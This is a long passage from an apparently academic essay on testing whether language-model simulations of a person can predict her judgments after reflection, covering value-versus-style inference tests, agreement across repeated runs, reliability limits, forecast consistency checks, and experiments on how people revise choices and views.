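1. The researchers tie a value to a surface feature. For example, they pair avoiding harm with formal language, and justice with informal language.
2. The model reads 5, 20 or 40 examples of a user choosing between AI assistants. The user always picks the formal assistant that avoids harm over the informal one that puts justice first, so either the value or the style could explain every choice.
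3. The researchers swap the styles. The assistant that avoids harm is now informal, and the one that puts justice first is formal.
4. The model predicts the user's next choice. Picking the informal assistant that avoids harm follows the value, and picking the formal one follows the style.

The score is the share of predictions that follow the value, so random guessing would give 0.5. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 averaged 0.30, and all scored below 0.5. More examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the average to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, perhaps because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features. The models did well in a separate check that stated the values outright, which suggests they struggle to infer a value from a pattern of choices.

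The test is a little unfair to the models because the examples support both explanations equally, and Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the choice matching the value is not always the reasonable prediction. Their checks with people told participants which value the user held, or which value and style the options combined, so they report no human score on the same task. Newer models may also behave differently. Still, the scores show that these models usually went with the surface feature when a value explained the choices equally well.

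That tendency is a serious problem for a simulated adviser, because learning and reflection separate things that used to go together. So far, Maya has had meat and her father's cooking together. Once she knows how farmers raised the lamb, or has tasted a good lentil version of the stew, she can choose one without the other. A model that attributes her past choices to a love of meat will predict that she keeps eating it. Testing the model on her present choices would not have caught the mistake, because a love of meat and a love of her father's cooking predict those choices equally well. It would also be wrong to attribute every choice to deep values, since some people just like lamb, and ideal adviser theories count such tastes as part of their good.

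### Where the simulated person goes next

Sounding like the person is a weaker standard than matching their recorded answers. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) describes a "behaviourist" reading of "digital twin", which requires only that the person, or others who know them, would recognise the output as something the person might plausibly have said. The paper argues that current systems fall short even of this.

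But if a simulation predicted Maya's held-back answers about food, animals and family clearly better than the baseline without personal data, researchers would have good reason to think that its extrapolation starts close to her actual views on those subjects. They would know much less about whether the rest of the extrapolation is accurate, because even a perfect record of her present answers, such as a photocopy of her completed questionnaire, doesn't predict how those answers would change under ideal conditions.

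Two simulations could make the same predictions about everything Maya would say today but different predictions about how an hour of slaughterhouse footage would affect her. One might predict that she would give up meat within a week, and the other that she would look away and keep eating it. Choosing between them requires evidence about how people change, which could come from experiments or from surveys that question the same people year after year, such as the Dutch LISS panel.

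## Agreement across repeated simulation runs

Experiments on how people change can take months, while running a simulation of Maya again takes seconds. It is therefore tempting to run the simulation many times and treat agreement between the runs as a sign that the forecast is accurate. If 97 runs out of 100 predict that Maya would want to stop eating meat after full reflection, that sounds convincing. How convincing it should be depends on what the researcher changed from one run to the next. There are four main options:

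- Repeat the identical prompt. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the answer can vary, and repetition measures by how much.
- Reword the prompt, translate it, or add a detail that shouldn't matter. If the forecast moves, it depends on the phrasing as well as on Maya.
- Give the same interview to a different model. If the two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong about Maya, perhaps because of quirks in its training.
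- Change the route of idealization. The simulated Maya could hear the arguments about animals before the arguments about family or after them, and could reflect for a week or a year. If the forecast changes, either the model handles one route badly or Maya's considered view really does depend on the route.

### Averaging and shared error

Suppose a researcher averages the forecasts from k runs. Each run's error has three parts. The bias, b, is the same for everyone, such as a tendency to predict too much concern for animals. The shared error differs from person to person but is the same in every run for one person. For example, the model might misread what Maya said about her father in the same way every time. The fresh error comes from randomness in each run.

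Let s² be the variance of the shared and fresh errors together, and let r be the shared error's part of it. Then r is also the correlation between the errors of any two runs, and the mean of k runs has variance

[k s² + k(k − 1) r s²] / k² = s² (r + (1 − r)/k)

The first term on the left adds up the variances of the k runs, and the second adds the r s² from every pairing of one run with another. As k grows, (1 − r)/k approaches zero and r doesn't change. With r = 0.6 and k = 100, the variance is s²(0.6 + 0.004) = 0.604 s². A hundred such runs reduce the variance about as much as 1.7 independent runs would, and a million would reduce it hardly any further. Averaging doesn't change the bias, so the expected squared error is b² plus this variance.

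Say s is 2 points on Maya's 0-to-10 scale. Leaving bias aside, averaging a hundred runs reduces the typical error from 2 points to about 1.55. The researcher can't see how much error remains, because only the fresh error shows up as differences between runs. The runs would scatter with a standard deviation of about 1.26. The usual formula for the uncertainty of an average divides this by 10, which gives 0.13 points, about a twelfth of the error that remains.

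The figure of 0.6 is invented. Researchers can estimate r for questions like Maya's about present opinions, where they have real answers to compare with, but nobody can estimate it for ideal answers, because that would require knowing the errors.

Averaging repeated runs sometimes removes little error because the runs barely differ. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked the open model GPT-OSS-120B for the probabilities of various stock returns, five times each. It gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so averaging did little to remove the contradictions between its forecasts. Averaging helped more in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, where Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) combined ten runs of a forecaster that searches the news. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the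 event happened, 0 if not), improved by 6.6%.

### Reliability limits validity but does not guarantee it

A rule from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, shows how repeatability limits accuracy. If a measurement has reliability R₁ and the thing it is compared with has reliability R₂, their correlation can be at most √(R₁ × R₂), provided that their random errors are independent. A simulation with a reliability of 0.25 could therefore correlate at most 0.5 with anything, including people's ideal answers. A reliability of 0.81 raises the limit to 0.9. The rule sets no minimum, so even a perfectly reliable simulation can have no validity.

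Simulated people often answer quite consistently across repeated runs. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 language models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them fill in a 68-item questionnaire about work and organisational change. With 31 of the models, they simulated the same 30 employees 20 times each. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is high when scores vary much more between simulated people than between repeats for the same person. It ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, with a median of 0.87. By the conventional cut-offs, which *Elder-Sim* (2026) applies to simulated elderly people, 0.75 is good and 0.90 is excellent. The correlation was at least 0.78, a published figure for real people who retake the questionnaire, for 23 of the 31 models.

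Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also scored each model from 0 to 1 on how closely its answers resembled the human data as a whole. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which tied with two other models for the highest reliability, had two of the three lowest resemblance scores (0.59 and 0.61). Qwen 3.5 397B had a reliability of only 0.60 but ranked sixth of 37 for resemblance, with 0.78. These few cases don't establish a trend, but anyone who had chosen a model for its reliability could easily have chosen one of those that least resembled the human data.

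*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), a later audit, shows even more clearly that perfectly repeatable predictions can be inaccurate. It tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Most of these services give identical results every time, yet all 14 predicted individual employees' answers worse than a rule that used other employees' answer frequencies as the prediction for everyone. This was partly because the employees' profiles contained little useful information. Even a statistical model fitted to real answers gained only 1.0% from them, and an interview like Maya's would contain more.

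### Other wordings and other models

Rewording a prompt is a harder test than repeating it. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė switched the questionnaire from Lithuanian to English in the first audit, the models' average answer to an item moved by 0.26 points, compared with 0.05 between two runs of the same prompt. Repetition alone would have made the answers seem about five times as stable as they were. Andrews and Sarkar found that even a note saying that the user had drunk coffee that morning made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts contradict one another more.

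The first audit gives little reason to expect that models from different companies make different mistakes, which would lower r and make averaging worthwhile. On the resemblance scale, pairs of models scored 0.73 with each other on average, while the median model scored 0.71 with the humans. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged all the models' answers for each employee, the result scored 0.56, lower than any single model. They suggest that the models err in the same directions.

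That is plausible, but the score is weak evidence for it. Averaging also reduces the differences between simulated people, which lowers the resemblance score even if the models' errors are independent. Averaging several models could still help Maya, who wants one good forecast rather than a realistic population. Researchers would have to score averaged predictions of individual answers to find out.

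### Variety and stability

Simulated people's answers tend to be too easy to predict from their group. Attempts to fix this tend to make each person's answers too unpredictable. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) studied this problem in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, using three model families and three American surveys. They gave the models only each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology.

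The simulated respondents' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as those of real people. Party membership explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers as it did in real people's. The models mostly answered as typical Democrats or Republicans, whereas most real citizens hold some views that don't fit their party.

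Common remedies are to raise the temperature (a setting that makes a model's choices more random), tell the model to avoid party stereotypes, or add an invented life story. All three lower the correlations, but largely by making the answers noisier, since random answers don't correlate with anything. Bang and colleagues detected the noise by asking the same questions twice. With these remedies, retest reliability on one model, Qwen3.8-27B, was 33 to 59% of the human level over ten days. Real respondents switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases, and some of those switches were probably real changes of mind. Simulated respondents switched in 14.9 to 18.1% of cases, even with the best-performing version of each remedy.

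If each simulated person always gives their most likely answer, the answers are stable again, but the party stereotypes return and the people become too alike. These methods therefore don't produce simulated people who are both varied and consistent between runs.

As a fix, Bang and colleagues propose giving each simulated person lasting peculiarities. Before asking any questions, the program randomly sets how closely the person follows politics, how much they care about each of six broad values, and where they depart from their party. For example, the prompt might describe a Democrat as somewhat more conservative on climate than most people who share their politics. People who follow politics less get more of these departures, because political scientists have found that engaged citizens hold the most uniform sets of views. The method then makes each person's answers steadier and adjusts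 the totals to match published poll results.

On Qwen, the repaired respondents switched sides in 7.4% of cases, close to the human rate of 8.1%. On another model, Gemma, they switched in only 0.4% of cases, far less often than humans. When Bang and colleagues compared methods at equal reliability, the repaired respondents had the most realistic correlations in all six combinations of model and survey tested, though still less realistic than those of a second sample of real people.

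This is a good fix for simulating a population, but it could make a simulation of an individual worse. The peculiarities are random draws, not facts about anyone, and Bang and colleagues say that they match populations rather than individual respondents. A version of Maya built this way might firmly and repeatedly oppose animal welfare laws because the program happened to draw that trait, and retesting it would not reveal the error. A simulation of Maya also needs lasting peculiarities, but they have to come from her interview.

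### Logical consistency checks

Forecasters of distant events also lack a ground truth until the events happen, so nobody could score a prediction about 2028 in 2024. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, the two forecasts can't both be right. A bettor could sell a one-dollar bet on each party at those prices, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. The paper uses this guaranteed profit to measure how inconsistent the forecasts are.

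Paleka and colleagues used ten rules of this kind, and several would work for a simulated adviser. One rule says that a forecast must equal the average of the forecasts for each way an uncertain event could turn out, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the adviser gives a 40% chance that the farm visit on Maya's course will shock her. It predicts a 90% chance that she will want to stop eating meat if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Her overall chance must then be

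0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48

If the same adviser answers 80% when asked directly, at least one of its four numbers is wrong, and we can tell without waiting for Maya to take the course.

Other checks assume that Maya reasons without errors, as she would under ideal conditions. Anyone who wants to give up all meat should also want to give up lamb, so the probability that she wants to give up all meat should never be higher than the probability that she wants to give up lamb. But after a weekend of reading, the actual Maya might say she wants to give up meat but not her father's lamb stew, and an accurate simulation of her would have to reproduce that contradiction.

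More consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, but not in every test. Paleka and colleagues found that violations of a rule about conditional probabilities correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on questions from prediction websites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the simplest rule, that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1, the correlation was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions. Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models on stock returns and found that the ranking by consistency closely matched the ranking by accuracy (a correlation of 0.91). They measured consistency by the largest guaranteed profit available across a whole set of related forecasts, a method that also works for events that haven't happened yet.

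A bad forecaster can still be consistent. One that always forecasts 50% satisfies several of the rules, and one that forecasts with certainty that every stock will rise by exactly 150% satisfies them all. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, the forecasts became more consistent on those rules but not reliably more accurate.

Yuan and colleagues had more success by treating contradictions as a sign of faulty reasoning. They trained a small model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and revise them together. This removed 82 to 90% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, but only by 2.7% when they withheld the reasoning. Two methods that removed every contradiction were less useful. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the score by 2.8%, and prompting a language model without special training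 made it 4.0% worse. However, Yuan and colleagues' method learned from the outcomes of real events, and there will never be such outcomes for Maya's ideal answers.

Researchers disagree about how inconsistent current models are. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already handle the logic of related prediction markets reliably, while Andrews and Sarkar found that contradictions were common and often large. How the questions are asked seems to matter a lot. Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in a separate session, and when they gave GPT-OSS-120B all 14 related questions at once, the contradictions almost disappeared. So an adviser that is consistent within one conversation may contradict itself if Maya comes back the next day.

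### When the route changes the answer

Changing the order in which a model works through a problem also tests its consistency. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, tried this with Jev, a commercial decision model. They built simulated respondents by having Jev predict one answer, then predict the next with the first as input. When they reversed the order of two questions about race, 11.9% of the simulated people would have had to give different answers for the two versions of the population to match. For two questions about debt, the figure was 8.8%.

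The real survey has only one set of answers, so at least one of the two versions must be wrong by at least half the difference between them, or about 6% for the race questions. The same applies to Maya if she has a single ideal answer. If one route leads to 8 and another to 3, at least one forecast is off by at least 2.5 points.

Agreement between the orders doesn't show that a simulation matches real people. Wu and Xiao also used a method that predicts each later answer without the other as input, so the order can't affect it. On the race questions, its simulated population was still 23.1% away from the real one.

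### What disagreement can mean

Maya may not have one ideal answer, whereas a survey has one set of recorded answers. If her values don't settle the question, or if she has the "too many voices" that Sobel described, a good simulator should give different answers along different routes. If the order of sessions in a real two-week course would sway Maya, a simulation of that course should also change with the order. Disagreement between runs may therefore mean that the simulator is bad or that Maya has no settled answer.

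Wu and Xiao point out that if 60% of people give an answer, 60% may hold that view firmly, or each person may have a 60% chance of giving that answer on any given day. A single survey can't distinguish these possibilities, but retesting real people helps. Nearly everyone would repeat their answer in the first case, while only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²) would in the second.

Researchers can make the same comparison for a simulation, one question at a time. If Maya and people like her give steady answers about meat but the simulated Maya wavers, the wavering comes from the simulator, but if the people waver too, it might be accurate. To check routes of idealization, researchers can randomly assign similar people to different orders of sessions and see whether the order affects their answers. If it doesn't, but it greatly affects the answers of their simulations, the simulations are probably wrong about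 Maya too. None of this directly tests her ideal answer, since people can waver now about something they would settle after more thought.

### What agreement can mean

When the runs agree, the forecast may be accurate, or the model may be repeating a stereotype. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares two ways of simulating respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Measured by standard deviation, both kept only about a quarter of the variation in real people's answers. On seven questions about ethical norms, every simulated person gave the same answer. Adding more simulated people doesn't solve this. According to *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), simulated populations score in a few clusters near the human average on personality tests, with no one at the extremes. If Maya is unusual, these populations include no one like her.

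A hundred runs on one of those seven questions would agree perfectly about Maya, but they would also agree about her father and about a neighbour who has been vegan for thirty years. A simple control is therefore to run the simulation for a variety of other people. If it predicts that everyone would say 8 after reflection, the agreement about Maya is not evidence that the model has learned anything about her.

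The prediction could still be right, because full information might lead everyone to the same view of factory farming. But a model would produce the same hundred answers whether it had learned this or only a cliché about thoughtful people, so more runs can't show which it learned.

### Consistency as a filter

The best argument for checking agreement is that it can rule out bad simulators easily, without settling any philosophical questions or knowing the correct answer. If a simulator gives Maya an 8 on Monday and a 2 on Tuesday, with no new information in between, she can't use either answer as advice.

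How much the filter achieves depends on how many inaccurate simulators it removes. If 20 of 100 candidate simulators are accurate, a consistency test might pass 19 of them along with 48 of the 80 inaccurate ones. Of the 67 that pass, 28% would be accurate, only slightly more than the original 20%. A harder test that passed the same 19 but only 8 inaccurate ones would raise the share to 70%. Repeating the identical prompt is probably an easy test, given how reliable most models in the first audit were. Rewording the prompt, changing the order of arguments and checking conditional probabilities are harder tests, and some evidence from forecasting suggests that consistency on conditional probabilities tracks accuracy.

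The filter also has to allow for accurate simulations of undecided people. Requiring perfect agreement would reject them and favour simulators that give the same answer whatever the evidence. A more sensible standard is how consistently real people answer when asked again. When Bang and colleagues selected their settings, they penalised simulated people for being either more or less consistent than real ones. If real people like Maya change sides on a question about 8% of the time, a simulation that never changes sides on it needs explaining as much as one that does so 18% of the time.

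## Predicting judgments after longer thought and argument

To test directly whether a simulator can predict how Maya's judgments would change, researchers have to change her situation and ask her again. They can give her a free afternoon to think, a good argument, or a list of her own contradictions. Each of these is a partial idealization. Researchers also use factual briefings and group discussions, but the simplest idealizations are more time to think and an argument to think about.

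### How to score a forecast of change

Such a test could work as follows:

1. Maya rates her wish to give up meat at 1 out of 10.
2. The simulated adviser forecasts her rating after she has read a philosopher's case against eating meat and spent two hours writing a response. This is a sealed prediction. The researchers record it and don't show it to her, so it can't influence her.
3. Maya reads the argument and writes her response.
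4. She rates her wish again, and the researchers open the forecast.

Suppose the forecast was 4 and Maya answers 3. An error of one point sounds small, but people often change little, so the forecast needs comparing with the persistence baseline, which predicts that she will repeat her first answer. Over many people, the comparison is

skill = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared persistence errors)

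For Maya alone this gives 1 − 1²/2² = 0.75. A skill of 0 means the adviser did no better than assuming that nobody changes, and a negative skill means it did worse.

A tougher baseline adds the average change to a person's first answer. If people who read the argument typically move up by 1.5 points, this baseline forecasts 2.5 for Maya. That forecast is more accurate than the adviser's, even though the only information it uses about her is her first answer.

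Maya might also have given a different answer the second time without reading anything. Researchers can allow for this by giving a random half of the participants an unrelated article and having the adviser predict both groups' second answers. A simulation with good updating fidelity, meaning it reproduces how people's views change, should predict that answers will shift after the argument but very little after the unrelated article.

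### Slow judgments from quick ones

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) reports the first direct attempt to predict what people conclude after thinking for longer. Ought, an organisation that worked on the project, says on its web page *Predicting Slow Judgments* that a single slow judgment could take five hours of research. Evans and colleagues therefore collected many quick judgments and tested whether algorithms could use them to predict the slow ones.

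Participants did two tasks. In the first, they estimated the probability that one quantity was smaller than another, for example that the drive from London to Amsterdam is under 371 miles, without looking anything up. In the second, they estimated the probability that a politician's statement was true, with a search engine to help. On the first task, they had 15 seconds for a quick answer, then 60 more seconds to revise it, then another 180. On the second, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. More than 800 volunteers gave about 25,000 judgments.

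The algorithms had to predict slow judgments that Evans and colleagues had held back. The table gives the average squared error, so lower is better.

| Prediction | Political statements | Estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Neural network that models users and questions | 0.130 | 0.136 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Average answer people give when the truth is known | 0.112 | 0.111 |
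| The true answer, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |

The regression, the best of the real algorithms, used no information about who was answering, so its success shows some ability to predict people in general but none to predict individuals. The last two rows come from imaginary forecasters who already know the facts. One of them assumes that every participant will be certain of the right answer, and it does much worse than always predicting 50%. A simulated adviser could easily make the same mistake. Even if it knew the conclusion of perfect reasoning about meat, it would forecast Maya's judgment badly if it assumed that two hours of thought would lead her to it.

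In the same report, Evans and colleagues explain why they consider the dataset poor for testing algorithms. Slow judgments were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than they had hoped. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer on each task, so differences between people were hard to tell from noise. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the algorithms couldn't learn much from the wording of the questions. For future work, they recommend tasks that need more research, more answers per person, and a record of the steps people take while deliberating.

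Another limitation for anyone interested in ideal advisers is that the algorithms mostly predicted people's final answers without knowing their quick ones. Evans and colleagues usually removed the participant's quick answer to the question being predicted, to keep the test separate from the training data. A better test of a simulated adviser would supply that answer and score the forecast against a persistence baseline, which predicts that the answer won't change.

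Evans and colleagues tried language models, but the models of the time overfitted the small dataset. Current models understand such questions without special training, which removes one obstacle. However, Park, Peng and their colleagues scored simulated people on ordinary answers, which the humans gave without extra time to think. Letting the model think for longer does not fill this gap, because the extra reasoning is the model's own and the humans have done none for it to match.

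Both of the 2018 tasks also had correct answers, which makes careful people more likely to agree. Evans and colleagues also tried a task without correct answers, which was the closest to Maya's question. They asked researchers how useful particular machine learning papers were for their own work, but abandoned the task because too few volunteers took part.

### Reconsidering choices that break a rule

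Economists and psychologists have studied a different kind of reconsideration since the 1960s. They find people whose choices conflict with a principle of rational choice, point this out, and let them choose again. The best-known case is a pair of gambles devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Imagine drawing one of 100 tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
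| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B because A is certain, but prefer D to C. This breaks the sure-thing principle, an axiom of the statistician Leonard Savage, under which outcomes that are the same for both options should not affect the choice. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Without those tickets the two choices are identical, so anyone who picks A should also pick C. Savage broke the axiom when Allais first presented him with such a problem, then changed his answer and said he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original pattern was reasonable.

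Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this disagreement on ordinary people in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). Their 29 participants made hypothetical choices, read an argument against the position they had taken, and chose again. Few changed their minds, and breaking Savage's axiom remained the most common pattern. In a second experiment, participants read arguments for both positions before choosing. They found the argument against the axiom more convincing, yet most followed the axiom in the Allais problem. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball call this result puzzling in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020).

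People switched much more often in a repeat of the first experiment that used 147 people and real money. Of the 60 who had broken the axiom, 32 followed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had followed it, 33 broke it after reading Allais's. These changes almost cancelled out, so the share of people who broke the axiom stayed at about 41%.

A simulator that predicted no change would therefore get the overall rate almost exactly right but be wrong about 65 of the 147 people. Testing a simulator on this experiment means having it predict each person's second choice from their first choice and the argument they read. Some of the switching was probably random, and no simulator could predict that part. We can't tell how much was random because nobody chose again without reading an argument.

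Mongin (2019) recommends reviving a short series of experiments from the 1970s that elicited people's reasons as well as their choices. Having to predict reasons too would make the test more demanding. Two simulators might both predict that Maya will keep eating meat, but one might predict that she'll reject the argument and the other that she'll accept it but be unable to face telling her father. Her written response could show which simulator was right.

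### When people choose the rule themselves

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let participants choose their own principles, whereas in Slovic and Tversky's design the experimenter supplies the principle. They presented six axioms to 110 people, mostly students, as rules that could make decisions for them. Under transitivity, for example, someone who picks A over B and B over C automatically gets A over C. On average, about 85% of participants selected each rule.

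The participants then chose between lotteries and often broke the rules they had just adopted. In fact, people who had adopted a rule broke it as often as people who hadn't. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each conflict and let them change the choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything alone. Across 468 conflicts:

- In 47%, they changed their choices to fit the rule.
- In 13%, they dropped the rule.
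- In 37%, they left the conflict in place.
- In 3%, they made some other change.

When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a principle, they usually changed their choices. Support was weaker for independence, the principle closest to Savage's axiom. People changed their choices in 34% of conflicts with it, dropped the principle in 16% and left 47% unresolved. Tiredness may explain some of the unresolved conflicts, since people left more of them in a version of the experiment with more to review.

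To score a simulated adviser on this experiment, researchers would give it a person's rules and lottery choices and ask it to predict which of the four responses the person gave. Always predicting that people change their choices would be right 47% of the time. Predicting the most common response for each axiom would be right about 58% of the time, by Nielsen and Rehbeck's figures. An adviser would need to beat 58% before researchers could conclude that it can predict how a particular person resolves contradictions.

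Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, and described the same gamble in several ways. A student might take the risky option when a diagram showed two stages of chance but refuse it when the diagram showed only the final odds. The program then showed both choices on one screen and asked whether they should be the same, without stating any rule. As a placebo, it also showed pairs of choices that already agreed.

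Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, 46.0% of reviews of inconsistent pairs led students to make the pair consistent, while 1.9% of placebo reviews led to changes. Over the two sessions, the inconsistency rate fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. The one kind of inconsistency that didn't decline was that some students' choices at a later stage depended on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment. Benjamin and colleagues think this may be a real preference for a minority.

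The revisions tended towards riskier options. In Benjamin and colleagues' statistical model, this shift comes from fewer careless answers, with no clear change in the students' underlying attitude to risk. A simulator could therefore correctly predict riskier choices while wrongly assuming that the students had become more willing to take risks. Testing it on the placebo pairs would also overstate its skill, because predicting no change is right 98% of the time. The inconsistent pairs are more informative, because the simulator has to predict whether the student will revise and which of the two choices the student will keep.

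Such data are still scarce. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, a 2026 working paper, counts only a handful of experiments since 2010 that test whether people break these axioms by mistake or on purpose.

### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

*Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, by Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020), reports an experiment much closer to Maya's dinner than lotteries are. The researchers assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control, the ethics of charitable giving. Each group read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and had a 50-minute discussion led by a teaching assistant.

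After the class, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the control group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. In both groups, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat before the class. Afterwards, the share fell to 45% among those who had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the control group. The researchers separately tried to measure food choices with vouchers and detected no effect, but few students used the vouchers.

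So the class changed the stated view of about 14 students in 100, or more if it also moved some students the other way. Most students still didn't agree that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. A forecast that Maya would oppose factory farming after full reflection could still be right, since a reading and a discussion are a very small part of full reflection. But the result can be used to test whether a simulator that makes such forecasts also correctly predicts how little a single class changes people's views.

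Researchers could evaluate the simulator's forecasts with the Brier score. Forecasting a 43% chance of agreement for every student who took the meat class gives 0.43 × 0.57, or about 0.245. Forecasting that all of them would agree gives 0.57, which is far worse. To beat 0.245, the simulator has to identify which students end up agreeing. It should also forecast each student's meat purchases before and after the class, because a student may accept the argument and still buy meat.

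The test would need new classes, with sealed predictions, because a language model may have seen the published results in training. Asking for students' views both before and after the class would also help. Schwitzgebel and colleagues could not tell which part of the teaching changed behaviour. Assigning the article, the video and the discussion separately would show that, and also whether the simulator predicts that Maya would respond to reasons or to footage.

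### Deference to the experimenter

People in these studies may change their answers because they think someone wants them to. Nielsen and Rehbeck checked for this by also offering the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that picks C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Only about 10% of people adopted these rules. When their choices conflicted with one, they changed the choices in 20% of cases and dropped the rule in 35%, roughly the reverse of what they did with the real axioms. If people had only been doing what they thought was wanted, the results would have been similar for both.

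A less reassuring follow-up with 500 people online tested only independence and its opposite. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts with independence and 31% of conflicts with its opposite, so a revision in that experiment was hardly evidence that the rule was a good one. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that online participants paid less attention. People who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it, while above-average scorers did each about equally often.

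The placebo in Benjamin and colleagues' experiment shows that being asked to reconsider doesn't by itself make students change their answers. But students may have revised because they saw a contradiction on the screen and assumed they were supposed to remove it. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that their wording, "but in another question you chose", hinted at an error. Only about 1% of students who revised said they had chosen what the experimenters wanted, though people may not notice or admit such a motive.

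The restaurant receipts are better evidence, because students bought lunch away from the classroom and without a questionnaire. For Maya, researchers could also randomly choose whether she reads a case against eating meat or an equally well-written defence of it. If people like her move two points towards whichever they read, they are suggestible, and a good simulator should predict that. It would deserve its high score for predicting what Maya would think after an afternoon's reading. But an ideal adviser has no experimenter to please, so the forecast of her ideal answer should exclude the part of the change that comes from deference.

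### Coherence and better values

Even a sincere revision may only make someone's views more consistent. Suppose Maya believes it is wrong to make animals suffer for a minor pleasure, but also believes there is nothing wrong with her eating factory-farmed meat. She could give up the meat, give up the principle, or decide that her father's cooking is not a minor pleasure. Each would remove the contradiction, so consistency alone gives her no reason to prefer one. The people who changed their choices to fit Nielsen and Rehbeck's reversed rules also became more consistent.

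Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed, but did not show, that reconsidered choices are closer to what people would want under ideal conditions. They offer some evidence for this: agreement between students' choices in the two sessions rose from 68.1% for first choices to 72.2% for final ones, whereas removing contradictions at random should not have raised it. The students seem to have been moving towards something stable, but the rise is small, and the same questions may have pushed them the same way twice.

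The case for coherence is stronger when the contradiction comes from a mistake. Students who treated a two-stage gamble differently from a single gamble with the same final odds had often misjudged the odds, and any idealization would correct that. When asked why they had revised a choice, students said 45.7% of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38.4% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. A forecaster gets equal credit for predicting either kind of revision, although only the first clearly removes an error.

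## Randomized experiments that give people information

The most obvious difference between an ideal adviser and an ordinary person is that the adviser knows more. Economists and political scientists have run many experiments to find out what happens when ordinary people learn a little more. For Maya's question, such an experiment could work like this:

1. Researchers recruit 1,200 people who eat meat and ask them factual questions, such as what share of laying hens live in cages. Each person also rates their wish to give up meat from 0 to 10.
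2. A computer randomly picks half of them to read the correct answers. The others read an equally long text about something unrelated.
3. Everyone rates their wish to give up meat again.
4. The researchers compare the average ratings of the two groups.

The factual questions show who had something to learn. If Maya already knows how farmers keep hens, the text can't correct her beliefs about it. Asking the same questions afterwards shows whether people believed what they read. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) reviews studies of this kind in fields from finance to health economics.

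Random assignment is needed because people who know a lot about farming differ in other ways from people who know little. Many of them probably learned about it because they already cared about animals. Random assignment doesn't depend on how much anyone cares, so with enough people the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If their ratings then differ by more than chance would explain, the text caused the difference.

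### Estimates of enlightened preferences

An older method estimates informed opinion from ordinary surveys, without giving anyone information. The political scientists Larry Bartels and Scott Althaus developed it in the 1990s. Researchers measure each respondent's political knowledge and fit a statistical model that relates opinions to knowledge, age, education, income and other characteristics. They then use the model to predict what each respondent would say if they had the highest knowledge score and their other characteristics stayed the same. These predictions are often called enlightened preferences. Estimates for the United States suggested that a well-informed public would be more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others.

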